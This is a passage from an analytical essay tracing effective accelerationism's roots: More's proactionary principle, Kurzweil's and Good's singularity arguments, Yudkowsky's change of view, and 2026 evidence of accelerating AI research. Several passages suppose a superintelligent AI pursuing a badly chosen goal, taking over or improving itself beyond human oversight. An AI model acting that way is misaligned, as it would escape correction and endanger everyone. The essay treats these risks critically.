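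The Council insisted that it was "not condemning either biotechnological power or the pursuit of happiness". A reviewer for the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity, whose review was also titled *Beyond Therapy*, wrote that the Council's report ran to more than 300 pages without a single policy recommendation. The Extropians were still right to expect recommendations, because a month after their summit ended, the Council made some unanimously in *Reproduction and Responsibility* (2004), a report on regulating new biotechnologies.

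Natasha Vita-More chaired the Vital Progress Summit, an online discussion that ran from 15 to 29 February 2004. The Extropy Institute's page *Conferences & Summits* listed 13 keynote participants, including Ray Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. None came from the Council. The day before the summit opened, the Institute had already promised a "ProActionary Statement" in *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004).

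The organisers hoped to counter both *Beyond Therapy* and the precautionary principle at once. But the Council had written that the bigger ethical issues had "little to do with safety". Its members worried about what enhancement would do to people even if it worked perfectly, and a rule for weighing risks can't address that worry. Max More took it up separately in *Caution and the Way Forward* (2004), where he traced the fears of Kass and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama to a "deep metaphysical and existential anxiety". Such anxiety might explain why someone holds the view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

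In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) called "unfriendly" AI "the most daunting challenge of all", ahead of engineered pathogens and runaway nanobots. He still opposed Bill Joy's proposal to abandon whole fields of research, arguing that the work would go underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He wanted faster progress on defences, along with ethical and legal standards.

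### More's ten rules

More wrote the principle up from the summit's discussions, and by May 2004 it had appeared on Fight Aging!. He kept revising it. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, version 1.0, gave seven factors to consider "when restrictive measures are proposed", which put all the duties on the people proposing restrictions. In version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he extended them to anyone considering whether and how "to develop, deploy, or restrict new technologies". Inventors now had duties as well as regulators. He announced nine component principles and then listed ten:

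1. Freedom to innovate. People who propose a restriction bear the burden of proof.
2. Objectivity. Decision-makers follow an explicit procedure and rely on science rather than emotion, with disinterested experts, a devil's advocate and review panels to reduce bias.
3. Comprehensiveness. They consider every reasonable alternative, including doing nothing, and estimate what society would lose by giving the technology up.
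4. Openness. They take account of everyone the decision may affect and let those people contribute.
5. Simplicity. They use methods no more complex than necessary.
6. Triage. Known and proven threats come before hypothetical ones.
7. Symmetrical treatment. Natural risks count on the same basis as technological ones.
8. Proportionality. Decision-makers consider restrictions only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". If the activity also brings benefits, they discount the harm by how well people could adapt to it. Any restriction must be in proportion to the probable effects.
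9. Prioritisation. People come before other species, human health before the environment, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.
10. Renewal. They arrange to reopen the decision once conditions may have changed.

In November 2005, More sent the Extropians' mailing list a draft titled *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005). The draft merged triage into prioritisation and added a duty to let people make trade-offs according to their own values.

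A regulator who followed these rules could still weigh risks, consult the public, restrict a dangerous product and revise the restriction later, although More preferred compensating people for damage to prohibiting its cause. His rules on alternatives and openness resemble the text he was attacking. The Wingspread group also wanted a process that included "potentially affected parties" and an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". More stopped quoting their statement just before that passage. His complaint that believers in precaution never consider the drawbacks of their own restrictions is therefore unfair, since comparing alternatives is pointless without considering the drawbacks of each.

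More (2006) described the proactionary principle as "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". This is hard to reconcile with the first item on his list, which sets the burden of proof so that innovation is favoured whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

### The case for putting the burden on restrictions

More's argument for doing so, with a point about regulators' incentives that others often add, runs as follows:

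1. Refusing a technology has costs, just as allowing it does.
2. The costs of refusal are harder to see.
3. Regulators take the blame for harms they allow, but hardly any for benefits they prevent.
4. Regulators will therefore restrict too much unless the burden of proof falls on restrictions.

Refusing a technology does harm too. More lists chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays among the things earlier generations would have gone without if they had applied the precautionary principle widely. But the harm usually comes from delay, and it stops growing once somebody lifts the restriction. That is too late for patients who die during the delay, an objection More would surely raise given his interest in cryonics. But society can later reverse a wrong decision, unless it has allowed a technology that destroys it.

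Econlib (2007) praised More for his grasp of opportunity cost, in which the unseen progress lost by forbidding a change counts as much as visible damage. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, warned of "hidden substantial penalties" in leaving things as they are. But the damage from a technology can be just as hard to see, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet is even harder. Leaded petrol harmed children's brains for decades before governments banned it, and no parent could have traced one child's loss to one company's fuel.

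The claim about blame seems right for medicines. An official who approves a harmful drug is publicly blamed, while people who die waiting for a good drug may never know it existed. Companies have the opposite bias, because they keep the profits when a risk succeeds but other people bear much of the damage when it fails. Max More relied on the common law to correct this, since courts hold people liable for injuries they cause in proportion to the risk they could foresee. But a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and a large enough disaster would leave no courts and nobody to sue.

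If regulators are as timid as the argument implies, the natural remedy is to make them count lost benefits properly, which More's rules on comprehensiveness and symmetrical treatment already do. Shifting the burden of proof goes further, because it decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In those cases, it matters a great deal which mistakes people could recover from. More wanted society to learn "by acting", and people have learned to handle most inventions this way. Engineers built better bridges after earlier ones fell down, for example, but nobody would be left to learn from an error that ended civilisation.

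More's priorities make this harder to deal with. He ranked irreversible effects above passing ones, but also proven threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones. Extinction through a new technology can only be a hypothetical threat, because nobody would survive to record it.

He took up the objection himself in 2013, when he named superintelligent AI as one possible cause of extinction. He answered that stopping progress is also risky, and that if some people are trying to make superbugs, others had better develop faster ways to detect and defeat them. Kurzweil had argued similarly at the summit, using computer viruses as his example. The argument works fairly well where attack and defence are different technologies, such as a pathogen and a vaccine, but it is weaker where the proposed defence is more of the same dangerous technology. In his statement, Kurzweil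 imagined police nanobots to fight the bad ones but suggested no particular defence against unfriendly AI.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a new technology has a 90 per cent chance of saving 50 million lives, a 9.9 per cent chance of achieving nothing, and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. A few years of testing would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.01 per cent and leave the chance of success at 90 per cent. But 10 million of the people the technology could have saved would die in the meantime.

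Under strong precaution, the answer is no. The technology raises a threat of harm, and its makers can't show that it is harmless. They still couldn't after the tests, because a one in 10,000 chance of harm would remain. The lives the technology might save don't affect the decision.

The expected value is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, and it depends on whose lives count. A catastrophe would kill everyone alive and prevent later generations from existing, so the last row of the table assumes that 100 billion more people would otherwise have lived.

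| | Launch now | Test first | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 45 million | 36 million | 0 |
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 8 million | 0.8 million | 0 |
| Balance, counting only people now alive | +37 million | +35.2 million | 0 |
| Balance, counting future people too | −63 million | +25.2 million | 0 |

If only the living count, launching at once is slightly better than testing, and both are far better than a ban. If future people count as well, testing is the best choice and launching at once is the worst. Rio's weak form of precaution also favors testing only if future people count. Testing loses 9 million expected lives and averts 7.2 million expected deaths among the living, but it averts a loss of 97.2 million lives once future people are included.

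More allowed restrictions only against harm that is both severe and significantly probable, but he gave no figure for a significant probability, and the result of applying his rule depends on that figure. If one chance in a thousand is too small, the launch goes ahead whether the catastrophe would kill a thousand people or everyone. If it is large enough, the harm can't be discounted for adaptation, because the dead can't adapt, and a few years of testing looks proportionate.

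Expected value has no such cut-off, since a large enough harm makes up for a small probability. In his own summary of the principle, More favours measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts", which also suggests weighing the two together. He seems to have written two different tests into one principle.

His cut-off makes it harder to block a technology just by imagining a catastrophe, which is what More disliked about the precautionary principle. If 10 trillion future people were at stake, a catastrophe with about one chance in 220,000 would cancel the whole benefit of launching now, and nobody can reliably tell a risk of that size from one ten times smaller. But a minimum probability is a crude protection, because it also rules out small risks of extinction that are real.

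### Fuller, Lipinska and Thierer

In 2014 two books took the idea in opposite political directions. In *The Proactionary Imperative*, Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska turned More's principle into a duty. David and Meredith's review, also titled *The Proactionary Imperative*, summarised the book's argument that excessive caution holds back human potential and that citizens have a right to "liberate science". In an interview for the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller explained the principle as "embracing risk as an opportunity". More thought progress justified taking risks, whereas Fuller came close to recommending risk for its own sake.

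Fuller also gave the state a much larger role than an Extropian would have. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) argued that society should encourage as much risk-taking as our ancestors engaged in, including their "outright violent experiments", but with better monitoring and adequate compensation. The bioethicist Carl Elliott, reviewing the book, asked who would have to take these risks, and recalled the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. Compensation partly answers Elliott, at least if the subjects have agreed to take part, but, like liability, it assumes that there are survivors.

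The policy analyst Adam Thierer defended a default much like More's without appealing to transhumanism. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He thought courts, existing laws and public pressure could deal with most problems as they arose. He made an exception for harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. This exception answers more of the objection about extinction than More's cut-off does, but the word "immediate" would exclude a danger that builds slowly until it is too late to act.

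### Precaution in e/acc and AI policy

Andreessen's manifesto names the precautionary principle among its enemies and says it would have prevented "virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". More made nearly the same argument in 2004, writing that progress would have "ground to a halt" if earlier generations had applied the principle widely. Andreessen could have encountered the argument through Kurzweil, who spoke at the summit, or Kelly, who credited the proactionary principle to More, "the uber-extropian". He lists both among his patron saints, but nothing shows that he took the argument from either of them.

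He adopted only half of More's method for weighing restrictions. When he accuses those who hold AI back of murder, he counts the harm a restriction can do, as More's rule on comprehensiveness requires. But he offers no procedure for estimating the risks of leaving AI unrestricted and no test for when a restriction would be justified. Verdon and bayeslord offer neither in the *Notes*.

One reason may be that they have more confidence in the process. More (2013) wrote in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that transhumanists believe in the "possibility and desirability" of progress, "not its inevitability", and that they need to ward off risks. Someone who thinks the outcome depends on human decisions has more reason to want a careful way of making them than someone with faith in adaptation. If breakthroughs and disasters come from the same extremes, as Verdon claims, More's procedure would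 also be useless, because it assumes that people can restrict some dangers while keeping most of the benefits.

American legislators argued over the same default in 2025. Thierer had called for a "learning period" without new state laws on AI, and in May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate struck the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium would have applied however strong a state's evidence of harm, whereas More's proactionary principle would have allowed a restriction once the state had shown that the harm was probable and severe.

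A California law on the most powerful AI models, enacted that September, came closer to More's position. It requires developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but they don't have to prove a model harmless before releasing it. In 2026 Verdon preferred no AI regulation, at least for the time being, which is closer to the moratorium than to anything More proposed.

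## The singularity as a goal to be hastened

Many Extropians expected a singularity, and a few decided that the most useful thing anyone could do was to bring it closer. Verdon and bayeslord came to a similar conclusion in 2022 about what they called the "technocapital singularity". But "singularity" has had several meanings, and some give much better reasons for hurrying than others.

### Three ideas under one name

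Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom e/acc supporters treat as the chief doomer, was annoyed that people mashed different meanings of "singularity" together into "Singularity paste". He separated them in a short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007).

*Accelerating change* is the view that technological advances speed up further advances, so each century brings more change than the one before. Its bolder supporters add that progress follows smooth curves, which can be used to forecast when particular inventions will arrive. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) makes the fullest case for it.

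Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity", argued in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that technology would soon create minds greater than ours, a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He saw four ways it could happen: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so, people might merge with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain. Yudkowsky called this school the *event horizon*, because on its strong version nobody can predict what lies beyond the singularity. He explained that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But a spectator who can't guess a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will win, so a superior mind's goals may be easier to foresee than its methods.

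The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than Vinge's essay. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky traced it to a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still.

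The size of each step determines whether such a loop explodes. *Singularity Analysis*, an essay from the early web, describes an AI that uses each gain in intelligence to make its own code more efficient. If the further gains are too small, the process peters out. Yudkowsky later compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. If every improvement leads on average to 0.9 more of the same size, the total is only ten times the original, but at 1.1 it grows without limit. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the loop into better software, better chip designs and more chip production. AI will probably take over the software work first. Software also has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

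These three ideas support one another in their modest forms, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong forms conflict. For example, anyone who uses today's computing trends to describe the year 2099 assumes that the future is predictable and that smarter minds won't speed up the trends.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's argument has four steps, which Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, set out in their study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts:

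1. A single technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, tracing an S-curve.
2. As it levels off, another takes over. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, for example, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors.
3. Engineers use each technology to build the next, so each S-curve is steeper than the last.
4. Joined end to end, the S-curves form one exponential curve that doesn't level off.

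Kurzweil extends this curve back to the Big Bang and forward to 2045. In *So what is the singularity?*, he predicts that in that year people will create non-biological intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

He also claims that the twenty-first century will bring "20,000 years of progress", a line quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Roughly this figure follows if the rate of progress doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final rate. The century then contains 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460, years of progress at the starting rate. Counting each decade at its initial rate halves the total.

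Growth with a fixed doubling time is fast, but it never becomes infinite, so its curve has no special date on it. Such a date can appear only if the doubling time itself shrinks. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* opens with an example. Computing speed doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, they work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The table shows how many years a given number of doublings takes in each case, and adds a third case in which the doubling time shrinks more slowly.

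| Doublings | Always 2 years | Half as long each time (2, 1, ½, ¼ …) | Shrinking gently (2, 1, ⅔, ½ …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.996 | 5.86 |
| 100 | 200 | just under 4 | 10.37 |

In the middle column, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In the last column, the doubling time also falls towards zero, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no final date. Evidence that AI's doubling time has shortened is therefore not yet evidence of a singularity, which depends on how quickly the doubling time keeps shortening.

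Real processes don't reach infinity. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* notes that even if the whole Earth turned into uranium-235, a simple exponential could describe the explosion. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2007, describing an intelligence explosion that runs until it hits physical limits.

### Which curves, and for how long?

A forecaster of progress has to choose what to measure. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and based a general "Law of Acceleration" on that trend. He later applied the law to thought itself and, as Fisher and Severini recount, expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output stopped doubling every decade around the time of the First World War, but technology kept improving, so the trend Adams chose didn't measure progress in general.

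The forecaster Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks Kurzweil has made a similar mistake. The first half of an S-curve looks exponential, so the data alone can't show which kind of growth is under way. Kurzweil replied that they only disagree about how long the levelling off will take. Modis's own S-curve forecast of internet use was too low. In 2005 he expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92.

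Even curves that continue may not add up to general progress. A reader commenting on one of More's essays noted that American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent over the next 35 years, when computers spread everywhere. Steady exponential growth would have produced equal percentages, and an approaching singularity would have produced rising ones. Someone who replied under the essay, apparently More himself, agreed that recent decades do little to support a smooth exponential, and added that many enthusiasts instead expect a sudden break in the trend. They may be right, but they can't then cite the existing trend as proof that the break will come.

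Fisher and Severini also cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. On that estimate, a field must double its research effort every 13 years to keep improving at the same rate. This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's law if people do the research, since the supply of scientists is limited. It is less of a problem for Good's explosion, in which machines do the research.

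The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that even this would be enough. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the idea that self-improving machines will soon become far more intelligent than people rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Chess gives his doubts some support, because chess programs have needed exponentially more computing power to keep gaining rating points at a steady rate. But a rating point has no fixed value outside chess, and a steady gain in research ability might be worth far more than one in chess.

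### Accelerationists before e/acc

Good began the 1965 paper by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Yudkowsky was less cautious in *Staring into the Singularity*, which he wrote at 17. He said he had had enough of a planet where 150,000 people died every day. He wrote that humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, and that any problems that came afterwards were not for humans to solve. He told readers who didn't want machines to replace humanity that the singularity was the natural course of existence. Verdon and bayeslord made much the same appeal to nature 26 years later when they proposed to follow the "will of the universe".

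He turned this outlook into a programme in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). He defined a Singularitarian as someone who both thought it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and worked to make it happen. The same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to speed up this work.

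Hastening the singularity was an explicit aim, with a name, a doctrine and an organisation, two decades before e/acc. The parallel is close, and both movements used the idea to urge technically gifted people to build AI. But Yudkowsky put his hopes in a small team of programmers, whereas e/acc trusts competition among many. Nobody has shown that the idea passed from one movement to the other. Verdon and bayeslord don't credit Yudkowsky in the *Notes*, and by 2022 he was known for the opposite view.

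### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1996, Yudkowsky argued that people were dying, that a more intelligent mind could work out how to save them, and that people should therefore build one quickly. The argument left out a necessary step, which was that the mind would want to save them. At the time, he believed that right and wrong were matters of fact, which a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on. If there were no such facts, he reasoned, nothing mattered and nobody had anything to lose by trying.

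In a series of blog essays in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky described how he stopped believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what was right and do it. He had started to wonder what the machine should do if there were no moral facts to discover. He treated this as an unlikely case that a careful engineer should cover, and in 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long technical proposal on how to design a machine's goals. Over the next few years he came to see intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards some outcome, whatever that outcome is. On this view, a machine could be brilliant at physics and persuasion and use both to cover the planet with something worthless. He concluded that his early project could have killed everyone if it had worked.

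He went from accelerationist to doomer by changing one premise, about what a very intelligent mind would want. He still believed in the intelligence explosion. He had welcomed its speed because it would end suffering sooner, but now he feared that speed because nobody would have time to correct a badly chosen goal.

Good also became more pessimistic. In a 1998 autobiographical note, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, he recalled his opening sentence and suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines taking over.

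Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that safety matters more than speed if the future could hold an immense number of happy lives. Every year of delay loses some of those lives, which is a reason to hurry, but extinction would lose them all. If that future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, the same expected loss as a rise of one percentage point in the risk of extinction. On these assumptions, even a tiny improvement in safety is worth a very long wait.

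Anyone who counts only people now alive gets a different answer, since none of them can wait ten million years. But Verdon and bayeslord care about the long future of intelligence, as Bostrom does, so his calculation applies to them unless they can show that going faster doesn't increase the risk.

### The technocapital singularity

Verdon and bayeslord took the phrase "technocapital singularity" from Nick Land, directly or at second hand. Land began his essay *Meltdown* (1994) with the story that "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord define it as the "asymptotic limit" of civilisation's process of adaptation, and they want to hasten it.

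Mathematically, this could mean two opposite things. A curve can shoot up towards a vertical line that marks a date, as in the middle column of the table, or it can flatten out towards a ceiling. Only the first is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The second is the end of an S-curve. It is closer to a definition Yudkowsky found in an old Extropian FAQ, which placed the singularity at the moment of fastest progress, just before the slowdown. Verdon and bayeslord don't say which they mean, though their hopes of growth at ever grander scales suggest the first.

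E/acc is closest to accelerating change among Yudkowsky's three schools. Like Kurzweil, Verdon and bayeslord describe a single process that runs from physics through life to markets, and they expect it to continue. They leave out his dates and charts, so Modis's objection does not apply to them, but this also means that no one can check their claims.

Effective accelerationists agree with Vinge that nobody can plan the future in detail. But if what follows the singularity is really unpredictable, nobody can know that it is worth reaching sooner. Vinge, who was not enthusiastic about the singularity, listed the physical extinction of humanity among its possible results and expected it to come mainly because competitors wouldn't dare hold back. Verdon turns the same observation about competition into advice with "accelerate or die."

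The intelligence explosion is the version of the singularity that fits effective accelerationism least well. Good describes one machine and its successors growing more intelligent, while the *Notes* describe the whole economy doing so. If one laboratory's AI improves itself fast enough to leave every rival behind, the result is the singleton Verdon fears, and hurrying would help to create it. He therefore needs growth to be very fast but also widely spread.

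The economist Robin Hanson, another Extropian, argued in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that growth would be spread across the whole economy, with many firms trading improvements, rather than concentrated in one machine developed in isolation. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and every 15 years or so under industry, and after the next such jump it might double in weeks. His argument gives e/acc a better foundation than the *Notes* do. But it relies on a forecast that inventions will spread easily, which could prove wrong if companies keep their best models to themselves.

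### Brakes

Max More never shared the enthusiasm for a sudden break, and he was already disputing Vinge's timing in 1998. More returned to the subject in two 2025 newsletter essays, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" (June) and "The Non-Singular Singularity" (August). He expects a surge of progress rather than an explosion, because economic, social, organisational and psychological obstacles will slow the effects of even very capable machines. For instance, a brilliant factory design still needs investors, builders and customers. He also doubts that human-level AI would lead automatically to superintelligence. In the August essay, he asked whether people could keep accelerating change without setting off an intelligence explosion or losing all ability to predict the future.

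The obstacles More describes would slow change well in factories and hospitals but less well in AI research, much of which consists of writing and testing software inside a few companies that are eager to change. An explosion could therefore begin there while the rest of the economy barely changed, so More's wish for acceleration might conflict with his wish to avoid an explosion.

Fisher and Severini are more concerned with the belief that nothing could stop the process. They distinguish people who think AI will certainly transform society from those, like Bostrom, who think it probably will, and argue that the second group has borrowed from the first. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's method and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers ran, so by relying on their answers he may have reintroduced the idea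 of the singularity under a more respectable name.

Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. States and companies that think transformative AI is inevitable will race to be first, and if it does become inevitable, "it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors" came to believe it. They don't discuss e/acc, but their point applies to a movement that tells people to build faster because no one can stop the process. Such belief doesn't prove that the machines will work, just as Adams's belief in his straight line to infinity did not extend the coal boom.

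### Faster, inevitable, good

Fisher and Severini treat the pace of progress as a largely philosophical dispute, but by late 2026 there was considerable data on it. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text (here the company's own code) before later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the gains from two years of normal research had arrived at once. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) pointed out that the measure ignores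 reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems. More direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from Anthropic, where METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI's own work on AI research probably accounted for most of the increase, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. These results support accelerating change within AI and suggest that Good's feedback loop has begun. A single increase in speed can't show whether the doubling time will keep shrinking, and none of these figures measure technology outside AI.

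They also do not show that the acceleration is inevitable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was responding to a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories use pretraining loss to set common limits. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan thought loss had drawbacks as a basis for such limits but agreed that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Vinge would have expected the promises to fail, since the first company to break them would gain an advantage. That is a reason to doubt voluntary limits, but also a reason to think outside inspection and penalties for cheating would strengthen them.

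Whether faster progress is good depends on what the machines end up doing, which a loss curve can't show. Yudkowsky's view of how fast an intelligence explosion would be was the same in 1996 and a decade later.

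## Technology as an evolutionary force with its own direction

Verdon and bayeslord want to help along a process they believe the universe already favours. Writers in and around *Wired* had described technology in much the same way since about 1990, and they tended to treat four claims as one: technology changes by a process like natural selection, it moves in a particular direction, people cannot stop it, and its direction is good. None of these claims follows from the one before it. Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it, does not require the last claim, and some determinists have been horrified by where they thought technology was going.

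### Organisms, markets and microchips

In "The Made and the Born," the opening chapter of *Out of Control* (1994), Kevin Kelly, *Wired*'s first executive editor, classed cells, meadows, economies and brains together as "vivisystems" and argued that clockwork logic could not produce anything so complex. In his summary of the book, he argued that as people make machines and institutions more complex, they have to make them more biological to manage them. He expected artificial evolution, in which programmers breed software instead of designing it, to become the most potent force in technology. Modern AI partly fits that forecast. Engineers train neural networks without writing out their rules, but training usually adjusts one network step by step instead of selecting among competing networks.

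In *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, Kelly (2007) called technology as a whole system the "technium" and ranked it beside biologists' six kingdoms of life. The word covers "everything from UNIX code to *Hamlet*", according to The Week's *What Technology Wants by Kevin Kelly*. In *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010), he argued that particular technologies are inevitable and that people have a moral obligation to increase the amount of technology in the world. By "wants", Kelly means only that technology has a tendency, and when a Radiolab (2010) interviewer asked whether it had some kind of will, he compared it to a plant leaning towards the light.

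Michael Rothschild applied the comparison to whole economies in *Bionomics: The Inevitability of Capitalism* (1990). He compared the technical knowledge in books, blueprints and people's heads to DNA, and frustrated inventors who go off on their own to the small isolated populations in which new species form. FEE's *Book Review* (1991), a friendly notice from a free-market foundation, quotes his view that the forces of economic evolution are "too powerful to be stifled permanently". Yet Rothschild also thought technological change was intrinsically unpredictable, which was his case against planners. He can hold both views only if his prediction is very general, that markets will always return, and doesn't extend to what people will sell in them.

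George Gilder started from the physics of the microchip. Gilder (1989), in *Decentralism in Information Technology*, a chapter of his book *Microcosm*, argued as follows:

1. A connection inside a chip costs a few millionths of a cent. One between circuit boards costs about a dollar, and one between computers costs anything from a few thousand dollars to millions.
2. Engineers therefore save money by packing work onto single chips instead of wiring up large systems.
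3. Cheap, powerful chips help individuals at their own machines more than they help bureaucracies.
4. Power therefore moves "remorselessly down to the individual".

He called this the law of the microcosm, and by 1994 he expected microelectronics to undermine every totalitarian regime, according to a passage collected by Elon University. The first two steps are sound engineering at 1989 prices. The later steps are weaker, because a police force can buy cheap chips too. Some jobs also need more than one chip. Companies train the largest AI models on many thousands of connected chips, which few individuals can afford. A network that starts without an official centre doesn't stay that way either. Galloway, in *The Uses of Disorder*, points out that standards bodies still govern the internet's open protocols and that much of the internet runs on Amazon's computers.

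### From evolution to direction

Technology evolves in a loose sense. People vary existing designs, buyers keep some of the variants, and engineers copy those. But Kelly noticed that technologies, unlike species, almost never die out. For example, he estimated that American hobbyists still chip about a million stone arrowheads a year. He also accepted that people intentionally design technology, whereas life has no intelligent designer.

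Even if technological change resembled natural selection more closely, that would not show that it has a direction. Selection fits organisms to their surroundings, so cave animals can lose their eyes and gut parasites their digestive systems. A review of Kelly's book, also titled *What Technology Wants*, notes that Kelly concedes his belief in biological progress is unorthodox. Kelly therefore needs separate evidence that technology has a direction.

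Kelly sets out his evidence in *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010), a chapter of the same book. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on 14 February 1876. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 46 per cent believed that someone had beaten them to a result once or twice, and another 16 per cent said it had happened at least three times.

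Kelly's strongest example is the atomic bomb, because wartime secrecy kept the teams from copying one another. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, each derived the formula for the critical mass needed to sustain a chain reaction. Four ignored the formula as merely theoretical. Two built it into their experiments, and one of those made the bomb. The discovery seems to have been close to inevitable by then, but it was not inevitable that a team would use it.

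The psychologist Dean Simonton found that in 1,546 cases of invention and discovery, the numbers made separately by two people, three people and so on fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that happen independently. The historian Derek de Solla Price had compared this to blindfolded people reaching for apples on a tree. By chance, several people reach for some apples and nobody reaches for others. The table gives the proportion of cases for each number of people.

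| Average number of people reaching for each apple | Nobody takes it | One person does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 4% |

Kelly reads the pattern as a sign that individual inventors are interchangeable, and he is largely right. But the same mathematics implies that some discoveries go unmade, and historians can't list those. The chance of a discovery also depends on how many people are searching. If a law or a loss of funding cuts the number of searchers to a tenth, the chance that nobody finds a given thing in that period rises from 5 per cent to 74 per cent, though somebody may still find it later. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that a discovery will come while many people are looking for it, but it does little to show that society can't reduce their number.

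For prehistory, Kelly used the archaeologist John Troeng's list of 53 inventions that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in East Asia and Australia. They appeared in a very similar order in all three regions, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of that order is unavoidable, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread, but Kelly found no obvious reason why pottery always came before metalwork. But Troeng's list contains only inventions that appeared in all three regions, so it can't show how often a society never makes one. Mesoamerican potters, for example, put wheels on small figurines, but nobody there seems to have built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

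Technologies could also appear in a common order without technology moving towards more of anything. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed a measure that might show such a trend, the rate at which energy flows through each unit of a system's mass. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and a human brain uses about 14. But a toaster that weighs 1.5 kilograms and draws 900 watts has a rate of 600, so a high figure doesn't guarantee complexity. The figure can even fall when technology improves, as when a new chip of the same mass does the same work on half the power.

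### Technologies that people held back

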